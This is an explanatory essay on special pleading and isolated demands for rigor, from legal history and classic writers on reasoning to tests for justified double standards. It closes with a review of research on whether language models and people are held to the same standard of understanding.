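# Special pleading: double standards in arguments about AI

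## What special pleading is and how it relates to isolated demands for rigor

Special pleading is an informal fallacy in which someone holds others to a standard but exempts their own case, or a case they favour, without a good reason. A standard here means any general rule for judging cases, such as how much evidence a claim needs or what conduct a law permits. Judging two cases by different standards is a double standard, whether or not there is a good reason for it; special pleading is a double standard that lacks one. People make the charge in politics, in science, in family quarrels about housework, and lately in disputes about artificial intelligence. One of these is over whether critics ask more of a large language model than of a human being before they credit it with understanding. (A large language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text and then, usually,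 to answer questions and carry out tasks.)

An ordinary case comes from the roads of Suffolk County, New York. In 2004 Jeff Frayler, the president of the county's police union, told a newspaper that the union discouraged its members from giving tickets to fellow officers. Frayler thought that officers' families should have the benefit of the same "professional courtesy". Fallacy Files' *Special Pleading*, an entry in an online guide to fallacies, takes this as its main example, and the steps are easy to lay out:

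1. Drivers who break the speed limit should get a ticket.
2. This off-duty officer broke the speed limit.
3. But this driver is a police officer.
4. So this driver should not get a ticket.

The conclusion depends on the third line, which doesn't support it. The speed limit has exceptions, including one for police officers on duty, who may break it to chase a suspect or reach an emergency. But an off-duty officer in a private car has no more reason to speed than anyone else, and neither does the officer's cousin. The third line lacks a relevant difference, meaning a true difference between two cases that bears on what the standard is for. Restaurants that keep animals out have a relevant difference to justify letting guide dogs in, since some blind customers could not otherwise eat there.

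Exceptions to a rule can be legitimate, but it takes some method to tell the good ones from the bad. Bad ones can look respectable because people who want an exemption almost always cite some feature that sets them apart, rather than simply who they are, and that feature is often real.

### The name and its two senses

"Special pleading" was a term in English common law before it became the name of a fallacy. Dictionary.com's entry *special pleading* dates its first recorded use to 1675–85. Under the common law system, the parties, rather than the court, worked out what a trial was about. The plaintiff made a complaint, the defendant answered it, the plaintiff replied, and so on under rigid rules until one of them could not continue. The court then had to decide the point where they had stopped. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* (2017), a sceptical blog essay, points out that this forced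 both sides to be precise without relying on the judge to work out what they were arguing about.

It also led to technicalities. Litigants hired specialists called special pleaders to draft their papers, and a trivial mistake could defeat a claim. One nineteenth-century judge objected to a date without "A.D." after it because the writer might have meant a year before Christ. Parliament simplified the rules in 1852 and 1854, and the number of special pleaders fell from 74 in 1850 to 19 in 1860.

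In the technical legal sense, a special plea introduced a new fact to get around an allegation without denying it. The off-duty officer's argument is similar, since it offers a further fact without disputing the speed limit or the speedometer. The fallacy may not have taken its name from this similarity, because it is very hard to trace how the term passed from the courts to the lists of fallacies. The blog essay offers a looser explanation, which is that special pleading had a reputation for letting people win on technicalities, and lawyers and reformers spent much of the century arguing over whether to abolish the system.

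By then the phrase had also come to mean one-sided argument. The World English Historical Dictionary has an example from 1872, in which the scholar James Murray calls another man's argument "one of the most successful pieces of special pleading in existence". Dictionaries still record this sense, in which the speaker dwells on whatever helps the case and leaves out the rest. Barristers do this every day, while another barrister does the same for the other side, and it is doubtful that it is a fallacy. It is objectionable when the speaker hides evidence they know matters. Bradley Dowden's list of fallacies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a separate entry for that, "suppressed evidence". The discussion below uses the other sense of special pleading, the unjustified exemption.

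### How writers on reasoning have described it

People often make such an exemption without saying so. The British psychologist Robert Thouless (1930), in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*, described special pleading as using an argument in one context but not admitting it in another, where it would lead to the opposite conclusion. One of his examples is a Church dignitary who was campaigning to raise the stipends of poor clergymen but rebuked coal miners for wanting higher wages, on the grounds that an extra pound a week does not mean an extra pound's worth of happiness. Another is a well-off man who thinks his own large income is good because his spending, even on luxuries, helps trade and creates employment. He also thinks it good that his gardener has a small income, because the gardener would only waste more money on useless luxuries like going to the pictures. His two arguments contradict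 each other about whether luxury spending benefits the public. Thouless thought it useless to ask which one the man really believes, because he believes both and uses whichever suits the occasion.

The philosopher Susan Stebbing also discussed special pleading in *Thinking to Some Purpose* (1939), a popular guide to clear thinking. In her account, as Alwyn Edgar's *Book Review* relates it, special pleading occurs when someone makes an assertion that seems to apply to everyone but plainly doesn't mean it to apply to themselves. Her best example is a pamphlet in which Archdeacon Paley urged the labouring poor to be content. Paley told them that only people who have known fatigue can enjoy rest, and that the rich look on with envy. He never asks in that passage for the rich to be excused from hard labour, so the reader has to notice that he doesn't recommend it to them. Stebbing remarked that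 the poor may have found this envy hard to believe, since the rich showed no eagerness to join them.

People can also apply double standards to evidence. In *Historians' Fallacies*, the historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) used the name "statistical special pleading" for reading the evidence for one's thesis by one standard and the evidence against it by another. Fischer imagines a scholar who believes that Republican women tend to be blonde and Democratic women brunette. The scholar counts heads at the two party conventions and finds identical figures: 20 blondes, 40 brunettes and 10 others in each. The scholar then reclassifies some of the women. Ten of the blonde Democrats dye their hair, so they count as brunettes. Twenty-five of the brunette Republicans were blonde as children, so they count as blondes. Five women in each party have hair between dark blonde and light brown, and the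 scholar counts those Republicans as blondes and those Democrats as brunettes. The Republicans now have 50 blondes to 15 brunettes, and the Democrats 10 to 55.

Any one of these corrections could be defended, but the result is unreliable because nobody looked for dye among the Republicans or asked the Democrats about their childhoods. Fischer found the same problem in a real book, David Donald's *The Politics of Reconstruction* (1965). Donald's theory was that radical Republican congressmen held safe seats and moderate ones held precarious seats, but their average winning shares were 59.3 and 59.2 per cent respectively. Donald then argued that 52 per cent was safe for a radical in some states, while 58 per cent was not safe elsewhere.

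Dowden's definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers all of this. Under it, special pleading is the fallacy of applying a general principle to various situations but not to a special one that interests the arguer, "even though the general principle properly applies" there too. The word "properly" matters most because it allows justified exceptions, such as the guide dog.

It is less settled whether special pleading has to be deliberate. Thouless included it in a list of thirty-four "dishonest tricks", which suggests intent, and the older dictionary sense includes "disingenuous pleading". Yet Thouless also wrote that it usually comes from a speaker blinded by prejudice, and only sometimes from design. Dowden's definition doesn't require intent. Fischer went further, and thought the fault appears in almost everyone's work. His example is the economic historian Sir John Clapham,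 who went back to a copy of Arthur Young's *Travels in France* that he had taught from for years. Clapham found that he had marked every passage where Young mentioned a wretched Frenchman, but had left many of the happy ones unmarked. It seems best to side with Fischer, because readers can see uneven treatment of evidence but can't see the motive behind it.

Some writers doubt that special pleading is a separate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* opens with fifteen core fallacies from the textbook tradition, and special pleading is not among them. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* goes further and argues that the category is unnecessary. If a speaker accepts a rule but claims an exemption from it, he has contradicted himself. If only other people accept the rule, insisting on an exception is not an error of reasoning. If he gives a reason that has no bearing on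 the matter, logicians already call that irrelevance. On this view, the label adds little except a hint of bad character, presented as a neutral remark about logic.

Special pleading does come down to inconsistency or irrelevance, and anyone who makes the charge should be able to say which. The label is still useful because it helps a listener know where to look. The man with the gardener never contradicts himself within a single conversation about wages, so the contradiction shows only when someone compares that conversation with a different one about his own income.

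Thouless's remedy was to get the speaker to admit the general principle behind the argument, then apply it to the cases the speaker had ignored. For example, one public speaker objected to free milk for poor children because it would make Britain "a nation of milksops". Thouless would have asked whether milk does this to all children, and if so, whether the speaker meant to stop giving it to his own. Thouless also saw that the remedy could fail if the speaker had a narrower principle in mind, about milk at public expense rather than all milk. The speaker is entitled to say so before anyone refutes him.

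### Isolated demands for rigor

In all these cases the speaker is lenient with somebody. *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, a 2014 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes the same fault when the speaker is strict instead. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that a person applies only to claims they want to reject.

Alexander's first example recasts Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought, and nobody owns it. The ranchers can't think of an answer, but when Heraclitus takes his money to the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him as the man who deposited it. His doctrine may be good philosophy, but it would abolish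 all property, including his own, if it applied to everyone. He applies it only to other people's cows, so its only effect is to give him an unfair advantage.

In the other example, a team of economists finds that minimum wages help the economy, with p < 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time. An official called the Science Czar says this threshold is too weak and asks for p < 0.01. Five years later the team meets it, but the Czar objects that the study only shows a correlation and demands a randomized trial. Every country in the world then splits itself in half and runs two wage policies for ten years. The result holds. The Czar wonders about publication bias, since other teams may have run the same trial, found nothing interesting and never published. Up to this point he has been strict and quite possibly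 right, and Alexander has a good deal of sympathy for him. Then someone reports a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants towards the minimum wage making things slightly worse, and the Czar declares the debate over.

The six restaurants reveal the Czar's double standard, which his first three objections alone do not. It is the same inequality that Thouless and Fischer had described. Suppose that two sound studies are normally enough to establish a claim. A referee who accepts a favoured theory on one study but requires two for its rival gives the favourite a one-study advantage. A referee who requires two for the favourite and three for the rival gives it the same advantage. We can call the first referee too lenient on the favourite and the second too strict on the rival only if we agree that two is the right number. If we don't agree, we can object only to the gap between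 the standards. That objection doesn't settle how to close the gap, since Heraclitus could become consistent by giving up his bank account or by giving back the cows.

Special pleading is easier to spot than an isolated demand for rigor, because a person who asks for an exemption has usually put the rule and the exception side by side. A person who makes an isolated demand shows only their strictness, which looks like a virtue. Their leniency shows up in the claims they have accepted without objection at other times.

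For the same reason, a strict demand isn't necessarily an isolated one. Alexander's example is the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the factor analysis behind IQ (the statistical method for inferring one general ability from many test scores). Alexander doesn't object to this, because Shalizi is that strict about everything. Alexander is suspicious of people who readily talk about blood pressure and the crime rate, which are also rough composite measures, but demand a perfect statistical proof only when the subject is IQ. The same demand would be fair from Shalizi and unfair from them, so calling a demand isolated requires knowing something about what else the person has accepted.

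### Hypocrisy, true Scotsmen and goalposts

Some other faults resemble special pleading. Hypocrisy is a gap between what people preach and what they do. A smoker who tells others to quit may be a hypocrite, but this isn't special pleading unless the smoker argues that the advice applies only to other people. Rejecting the advice because it comes from a smoker is a different mistake, called *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"). It Responds to a criticism by saying that the critic does the same thing, without addressing whether the criticism is right.

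The "no true Scotsman" move, which the philosopher Antony Flew named, protects a generalization by redefining its terms. Someone declares that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets a Scotsman who does, and concludes that he can't be a true Scotsman. This move excludes the counterexample from the category, while special pleading keeps it in and claims an exemption. The off-duty officer is still a driver who was speeding, and claims only that the penalty should not follow.

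Shifting the goalposts means changing what would settle a question after the other side has met the earlier requirement, or adjusting one's own claim slightly each time somebody refutes it. A podcast notice on Boing Boing (2016) conflates this with special pleading, and the two often occur together. The Science Czar shifts the goalposts twice before the Ohio restaurants come up, once when the economists reach p < 0.01 and again when their randomized trial succeeds. If he had then treated the restaurants just as harshly, he would still have shifted the goalposts, but the economists could not have accused him of a double standard.

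## How to test whether a double standard is justified

The burden of justification initially falls on the person who treats two similar cases differently. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca called the idea behind this presumption the rule of justice, which requires "giving identical treatment to beings or situations of the same kind". *What Makes an Argument Strong?* (Scott, 2024) explains that they based the rule on a principle of inertia, which holds that it is reasonable to keep an existing opinion or practice and unreasonable to give it up for no reason. For example, a judge can justify following a precedent by pointing to it, but has to explain any departure from it.

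The rule is purely formal, because it doesn't specify which cases are of the same kind. Perelman (1965), in *Justice and Justification*, imagined a society that values height above everything else and treats people in proportion to it. Its officials could follow the rule of justice and show no favouritism. ICAR's *Rule of Justice*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, concludes that the rule prevents arbitrariness but not injustice. It gives the example of a general in a novel by Ahmadou Kourouma who shoots all thieves, whether they stole a needle or an ox. The general is consistent, but "thief" is too broad a category for deciding who should die.

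Judging whether two cases are alike requires knowing what the standard is for. Perelman thought that people in each culture and discipline work this out for themselves. A tax office and a blood bank can fairly sort the same people differently, one by income and the other by blood group.

### The six steps

1. Write the standard as a general rule, with no names in it.
2. Check that one person holds both judgements.
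3. Check that the rule covers both cases.
4. State the difference that the person offers between them.
5. Ask whether the difference is true, whether it bears on what the standard is for, whether the person applies it to every case that has it, and whether they would accept it if it counted against them.
6. If the difference fails, choose a repair: hold both cases to the strict standard, hold both to the lenient one, or change the rule.

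*Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023) describes an office dispute that can illustrate these tests. A manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend on an urgent project. Taylor asks why Rowan, a co-worker, doesn't have to, and the manager answers that Rowan's hockey team is playing a cup final. The rule might be that anyone who can do urgent work should come in unless they have an important engagement. The same manager made both decisions, and the rule covers both workers. The manager's reason for treating them differently is the match, which is a real difference and relevant to the purpose of the exception, since missing a final is a bigger sacrifice than missing an ordinary Saturday.

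But the manager assumes that Rowan's plans matter more than whatever Taylor had planned, so the exception isn't open to everyone who might qualify for it. Bowell adds that a different fact could justify the decision. If Rowan had pulled out of a match to work an earlier weekend, it would be Taylor's turn. Without a fact like that, the manager could call both of them in, let both of them off, or replace the rule with a rota.

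A charge of a double standard can fail at any of the first three steps. The wording of the rule matters a good deal. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) describes a father who sends his child to bed at half past seven because everyone needs a good night's sleep. The child objects that his father stays up much later. If the rule is that everyone goes to bed at half past seven, the father breaks it. But the rule he appealed to is that people should get the sleep they need, and small children need more than adults do, so the same rule gives them different bedtimes.

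The second step rules out charges of inconsistency that combine the views of different people. If one reviewer finds a book too technical and another finds it too simple, they disagree with each other, but neither is inconsistent. In a published reply to *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Christoph Lumer allows that speakers also answer for the people they rely on as authorities. An organisation answers for both judgements if it has adopted both, but a loose movement whose members disagree has adopted neither. People also change their minds. Aikin mentions an atheist whose opponent objects that the atheist used to be an altar boy, which is no contradiction if he gave it up thirty years ago.

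As for the third step, critics sometimes extend a rule to cover whatever they have found out about someone. When the American moralist William Bennett turned out to be a gambler, people asked what right he had to criticise anybody. Aikin doubts that Bennett was a hypocrite. Bennett had condemned dishonesty, disloyalty and cowardice, and a rule against those vices hardly applies to gambling.

### Two good reasons for unequal demands

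Asking for more evidence is fair when a claim was less likely to begin with. For example, suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 9% of people who don't, so a positive result is ten times more likely if the patient is ill. A doctor gives the test to 1,000 patients whose symptoms suggest a 50% chance of the disease. About 450 of the 500 sick patients test positive, and so do about 45 of the 500 healthy ones, so a patient with a positive result has about a 91% chance of being ill. The doctor then tests 1,000 people without symptoms, of whom only 1% have the disease. About nine of the ten sick people test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy ones, so a person with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of being ill.

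Statisticians call the starting probability the prior. The quick way to do the calculation is to write the prior as odds and multiply by ten. Odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, which is 91%, while odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is 9%. Raising the 1% prior to 91% would take three independent results of this strength. A doctor who treats the patient with symptoms straight away, but orders more tests for the one without, is applying a single standard, which is to treat people once they are probably ill.

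This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone can say that a claim they dislike has a low prior. The questions in the fifth step help prevent this. The prior needs a basis, such as how often similar claims have proved true, and the speaker has to set priors for claims they like in the same way. A low prior also determines how much more evidence is needed, and it rises as supporting evidence comes in. Scott Alexander's Science Czar might have pleaded a low prior in his early objections to the minimum-wage research, but he can't plead the same prior after a worldwide randomized trial has confirmed the result.

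The other good reason is that more may be at stake. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 1%, because 1% of $100 is $1. A bet that costs $1 and returns $2 is worth taking only when the chance of winning is above 50%. So it is consistent to give the patient with a 9% chance of illness a cheap and harmless drug while refusing an even-money bet that he is ill, because both choices follow the rule of acting when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

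High stakes justify acting on weaker evidence, but they don't make the danger more probable, so "this would be terrible" is no reason to conclude "this will probably happen." The 1% threshold is also correct only if the precaution always works. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%, and any side effects raise it further. And a person who acts on a 1% chance of one disaster should be willing to do the same for other disasters when the harm and the burden of the precaution are the same, including disasters that their political opponents worry about.

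### The swap test

People often can't tell what their own verdicts are based on. They can check with the swap test, by exchanging the names or labels of the two cases and seeing whether they still reach the same verdict on the same facts.

Most people run this test in their heads, or on someone else's behalf, as in "you'd be singing a different tune if it were your team". Anderson and colleagues call this a subjunctive *tu quoque*, since it concerns what a person would say rather than what they have said. They think it can be a fair challenge to a football fan who denies that his team plays dirty, because loyalty distorts how people see fouls. In a 1954 study that they cite, Dartmouth and Princeton supporters gave conflicting accounts of the same match, each favouring their own side. But a swap is relevant only if it would improve the person's judgement, and some swaps make it worse. An opponent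 of the death penalty might well want revenge if someone murdered her child, and grief would make it harder for her to work out a proportionate punishment. Lumer adds that the accused can simply deny the prediction, and usually knows their own mind better than the accuser does.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by actually swapping the labels. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty of the exercises in English translation, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of the two passages better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

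| Labels | People choosing the GPT-4 passage | AI models choosing the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The gap between the last two rows measures the bias towards the human label. It was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier.

The models also had to explain their choices, and when the labels were swapped, their criteria often switched to favor the other version. In the Cockney exercise, they chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time under correct labels, and one model dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". Under swapped labels, they chose it 90% of the time, and another model called the published translation "caricatured". Another exercise banned the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. The models chose its faulty version more than twice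 as often when it was labeled as human-written. People, by contrast, chose it less often under the human label, though only about thirty people saw each version of the labels.

The human figure of 13.7 points needs some caution, because some readers may have been deferring to a famous name. The labels in the main experiment were "Human-written, by Queneau" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they ran that version only on the models.

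Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty. They preregistered their experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each of 254 people read one very short story written by Claude, another language model. The story carried an American fiction writer's name, Claude's name, or no name. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

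The two results are compatible. Todasco and Cesare had enough readers to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Their readers also rated a single story, whereas Haverals and Martin's chose between two passages with the labels side by side. In addition, Todasco and Cesare's average combines readers who responded differently. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, while those who liked AI showed no such reluctance. This evidence is too little to conclude that people in general hold AI writing to a harsher standard, although some people clearly do in some settings.

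A swap test can show that a label changed the verdict, but not that the label should have been ignored. If we swap "adult" and "child" in the bedtime dispute, the right bedtimes swap too. A true label is worth using when it is relevant to the question and adds information that isn't in the text. Haverals and Martin asked only which passage better fit a style, and the judges could read both passages. An unsure reader might still have had reason to rely on the label if human-written passages usually fit better, but people who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's versions.

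Authorship does matter, however, when the question is how much work went into a story. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human-written, and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written. Anyone who wants to reward effort has good reason to ask who wrote the story, and to want an honest answer, since the human label in this experiment was false. A similar question arises about what a test score means when a language model achieves it rather than a person.

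### How the charge goes wrong

The most common defence against a charge of double standards is that the cases differ, and sometimes they do. Suppose a doctor believes a positive test result for a patient with symptoms but doubts the same result for a patient without them. If the second patient complains of a double standard, he is drawing a false parity, because he was less likely to have the disease before the test. Before making the charge, it helps to look for the best difference the other side could offer, because they will look for one too.

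*Tu quoque*, the "you too" reply, is harder to resist. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) reviews experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated how reasonable each reply was, from 1 to 7. *Tu quoque* averaged 4.45, the only fallacy tested that scored above the midpoint of 4. Plain personal abuse scored 2.91.

Aikin argues that habitual hypocrisy can be a reason to distrust people when we are relying on their word, or to suspect that their advice is too hard to follow. But hypocrisy doesn't make the advice wrong, and it can even support it. Aikin notes that when a father who can't stop smoking warns his son that cigarettes are addictive, the father's own addiction is good evidence for the warning.

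Charges of unfair treatment can be irrelevant in the same way. In another of Bowell's examples, a father tells Billy to tidy his room before football practice, and Billy protests that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad and Bobby has already gone out. Billy may be right that this is unfair, but his room is still a mess. Taylor's complaint about the weekend is stronger because that dispute is about how to share a burden, so what the manager asks of Rowan matters.

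"What about" questions deserve an answer on their merits. Governments have used them for decades to change the subject from their own abuses. But Bowell also discusses an essay in which Jay Marlowe asks why New Zealand welcomed Ukrainians when it had done much less for other people fleeing violence. Marlowe compares two policies of the same government and proposes fixing the inconsistency by admitting more refugees from elsewhere. *What About Whataboutism?* adds that such questions can be about whether someone has considered all the evidence, since a person may be consistent about the cases they have looked at and still have missed the ones that matter.

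Even a sound charge of special pleading doesn't settle which judgement was mistaken, as with Heraclitus and the cows, and Lumer adds that both may be. Billy's father could become consistent by calling Bobby home or by letting Billy off. To choose, he has to consider the rule's purpose and the harm each change would do. Holding everyone to a strict standard of evidence will reject more true claims than a lenient standard would, but let in fewer false ones, so the better choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

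Becoming consistent does not always satisfy the critic. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) takes an example from the television drama *The Good Wife*. Ms Dahl, a wedding planner, refuses to work for a gay couple because her religion forbids her to arrange sinners' weddings. A lawyer gets her to admit that Jesus condemned divorce but never homosexuality, and that she has planned two weddings in the past year for previously married people. Dahl could make her practice match her principle by promising to ask every couple about divorce from now on, but the lawyer would still want to know why divorce had never troubled her until someone brought it up in court. Barceló Aspeitia argues that the real purpose of many such charges is to get the other person to give their true reason, because the critic suspects that the stated one is false.

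## Are people and language models held to the same standard of understanding?

The complaint that machines face a harsher test than people is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator types questions to a machine and a person in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing then answered a series of objections, and in two of his answers he accused the objector of exempting people from a test that machines have to pass.

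One objection relies on a result in mathematical logic that, for any digital computer, there are yes-or-no questions it will either answer wrongly or never answer. The objector concludes that machines have a limitation that the human mind does not. Turing replied that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human mind has no such limitation. He added that people give wrong answers too often to be justified in feeling very pleased when a machine gives one.

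The other objection came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, who said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it wrote it. Turing answered that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of a person. Instead of demanding this of each other, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to give way if a machine could defend its sonnet line by line in an oral exam. Teachers use such exams to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion".

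The reply to the mathematicians works because their argument needs a premise about people that nobody had supplied. The reply to Jefferson is easier to dispute. Each of us knows that we think, and other people have brains like ours and behave like us, whereas a computer could share only the behaviour. That difference might justify a lower prior for the machine, as for the patient without symptoms, but it doesn't justify ignoring later evidence.

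Turing also admitted that his imitation game put machines at a disadvantage. If a man had to pass for a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise do something that counts as thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing set this worry aside because it would not matter if a machine played the game well, but a machine's failure may show only that it is unlike us.

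### "Just a next-token predictor"

Modern critics more often appeal to how developers train the models. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine the claim that such a system cannot think because it is "just a next-token predictor". They answer that people are likewise "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Nobody concludes from this that people can't think. A simple goal can produce a complicated system if complicated abilities help to reach it.

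A critic can reply that our ancestors evolved in a world much richer than a collection of text. Hussain and colleagues grant that this may matter. But then the argument rests on what text lacks rather than on the simplicity of the goal. They also point out that "just" is often out of date, since developers go on to train most models with human feedback and rewards for correct answers.

The comparison with evolution refutes one bad inference, but it doesn't show that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim it does. They also don't address critics who specify what the models lack. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this kind of criticism in 2020 with a story that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever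 octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it has no useful answer because it has never encountered any of the things the words refer to.

This standard is explicit enough to apply to people. We talk about quarks and the Andromeda galaxy without having touched either. One defence is that we belong to a community with a history of using those words, and some philosophers and linguists think a model trained on the community's writing might inherit the connection between the words and what they refer to in much the same way. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, of whom 51% thought that a model trained only on text could in principle understand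 language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, which is what it shows on a particular test under particular conditions. A student might do well by cheating, or panic and do badly despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that psychologists use the distinction to explain both people's successes and their failures, while researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away success. When a model fails, these researchers tend to conclude that it lacks the ability.

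Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the double standard comes from a reasonable wish not to see human qualities where there are none. They think this wish has led to the opposite fault, anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason. One form of this bias is ignoring the outside causes of a model's failure. Another is dismissing a model's success because it used a method that people don't use. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human does it that way. A model that has only memorised a giant table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table, as would a child who had memorised the same table.

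Sometimes a study excuses people's mistakes but counts models' mistakes against them. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) is a reply to researchers who had asked people and models whether sentences were grammatical. On sentences with one clause nested inside another, people were right only 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The earlier team attributed human mistakes to "performance factors", but it had tested the models under different conditions. People pressed one of two keys, while models gave open-ended answers that the researchers then coded as right or wrong.

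Nested sentences are also the best example of a result changing when people and models are tested under equal conditions. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the pair "man" and "holds" sits inside the pair "keys" and "are". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. They checked whether it gave the right form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The largest version made almost no mistakes on sentences without a phrase like "near the cabinet". When the sentences included such a phrase, all four versions did worse than chance on the inner verb if a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". People had stayed above chance in an earlier experiment with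 Italian sentences.

But the people in that experiment had received instructions, training examples and feedback, while GPT-2 had received only the sentences. So the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test on a later model, Chinchilla, and put a few solved examples before each question. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarises the results. With two examples, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost every structure. Both versions did better with eight examples than with two.

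Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, but size is unlikely to fully explain the difference in their results, because GPT-3, which is larger still, also failed to beat chance without examples, as Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Lampinen also reexamined the human data and found that even trained people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the hardest sentences.

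Unequal conditions can favour the models too. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) asked people and 31 models the same questions about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." (Whom did the student like?) On sentences of this type, people scored 32.3% and GPT-5 scored 98%. But people saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer, while GPT-5 had access to the whole sentence when answering. It would be wrong to conclude from the people's score that English speakers don't know English grammar.

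Critics can excuse any failure, by a person or a machine, as a performance error unless somebody tests that explanation. To test it, they can change the condition that supposedly caused the failure and see whether the score improves. Lampinen did this for the models. A critic who wants to excuse the people in the GPT-5 comparison should be willing to let them read the sentences on paper and accept the result.

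### The case for different tests

Turing's oral exam is based on the assumption that answers that would show understanding in a pupil also show it in a machine. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption can fail, and it makes the best argument for testing models differently from people.

An exam can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but it still works on people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake when writing haiku. So a teacher who hears the right definition can be fairly confident that the student understands the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions that supports this inference a keystone.

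"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone in terms of X, the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that humans might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A person who labels every string in S correctly therefore has the correct interpretation of the concept.

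Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might hold. If every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h, the keystone works on models too, because it already rules out every mistaken interpretation in F_h. But if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, one of those misunderstandings may agree with f* on every exam question and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the sham villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

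Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often language models misuse concepts they can define. Seven models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models were wrong about 27% of the time when classifying examples of it, and 40% of the time when generating or editing examples. The paper reports the classification failure rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale on which 1 means no better than guessing, and guessing gets half of these questions wrong.

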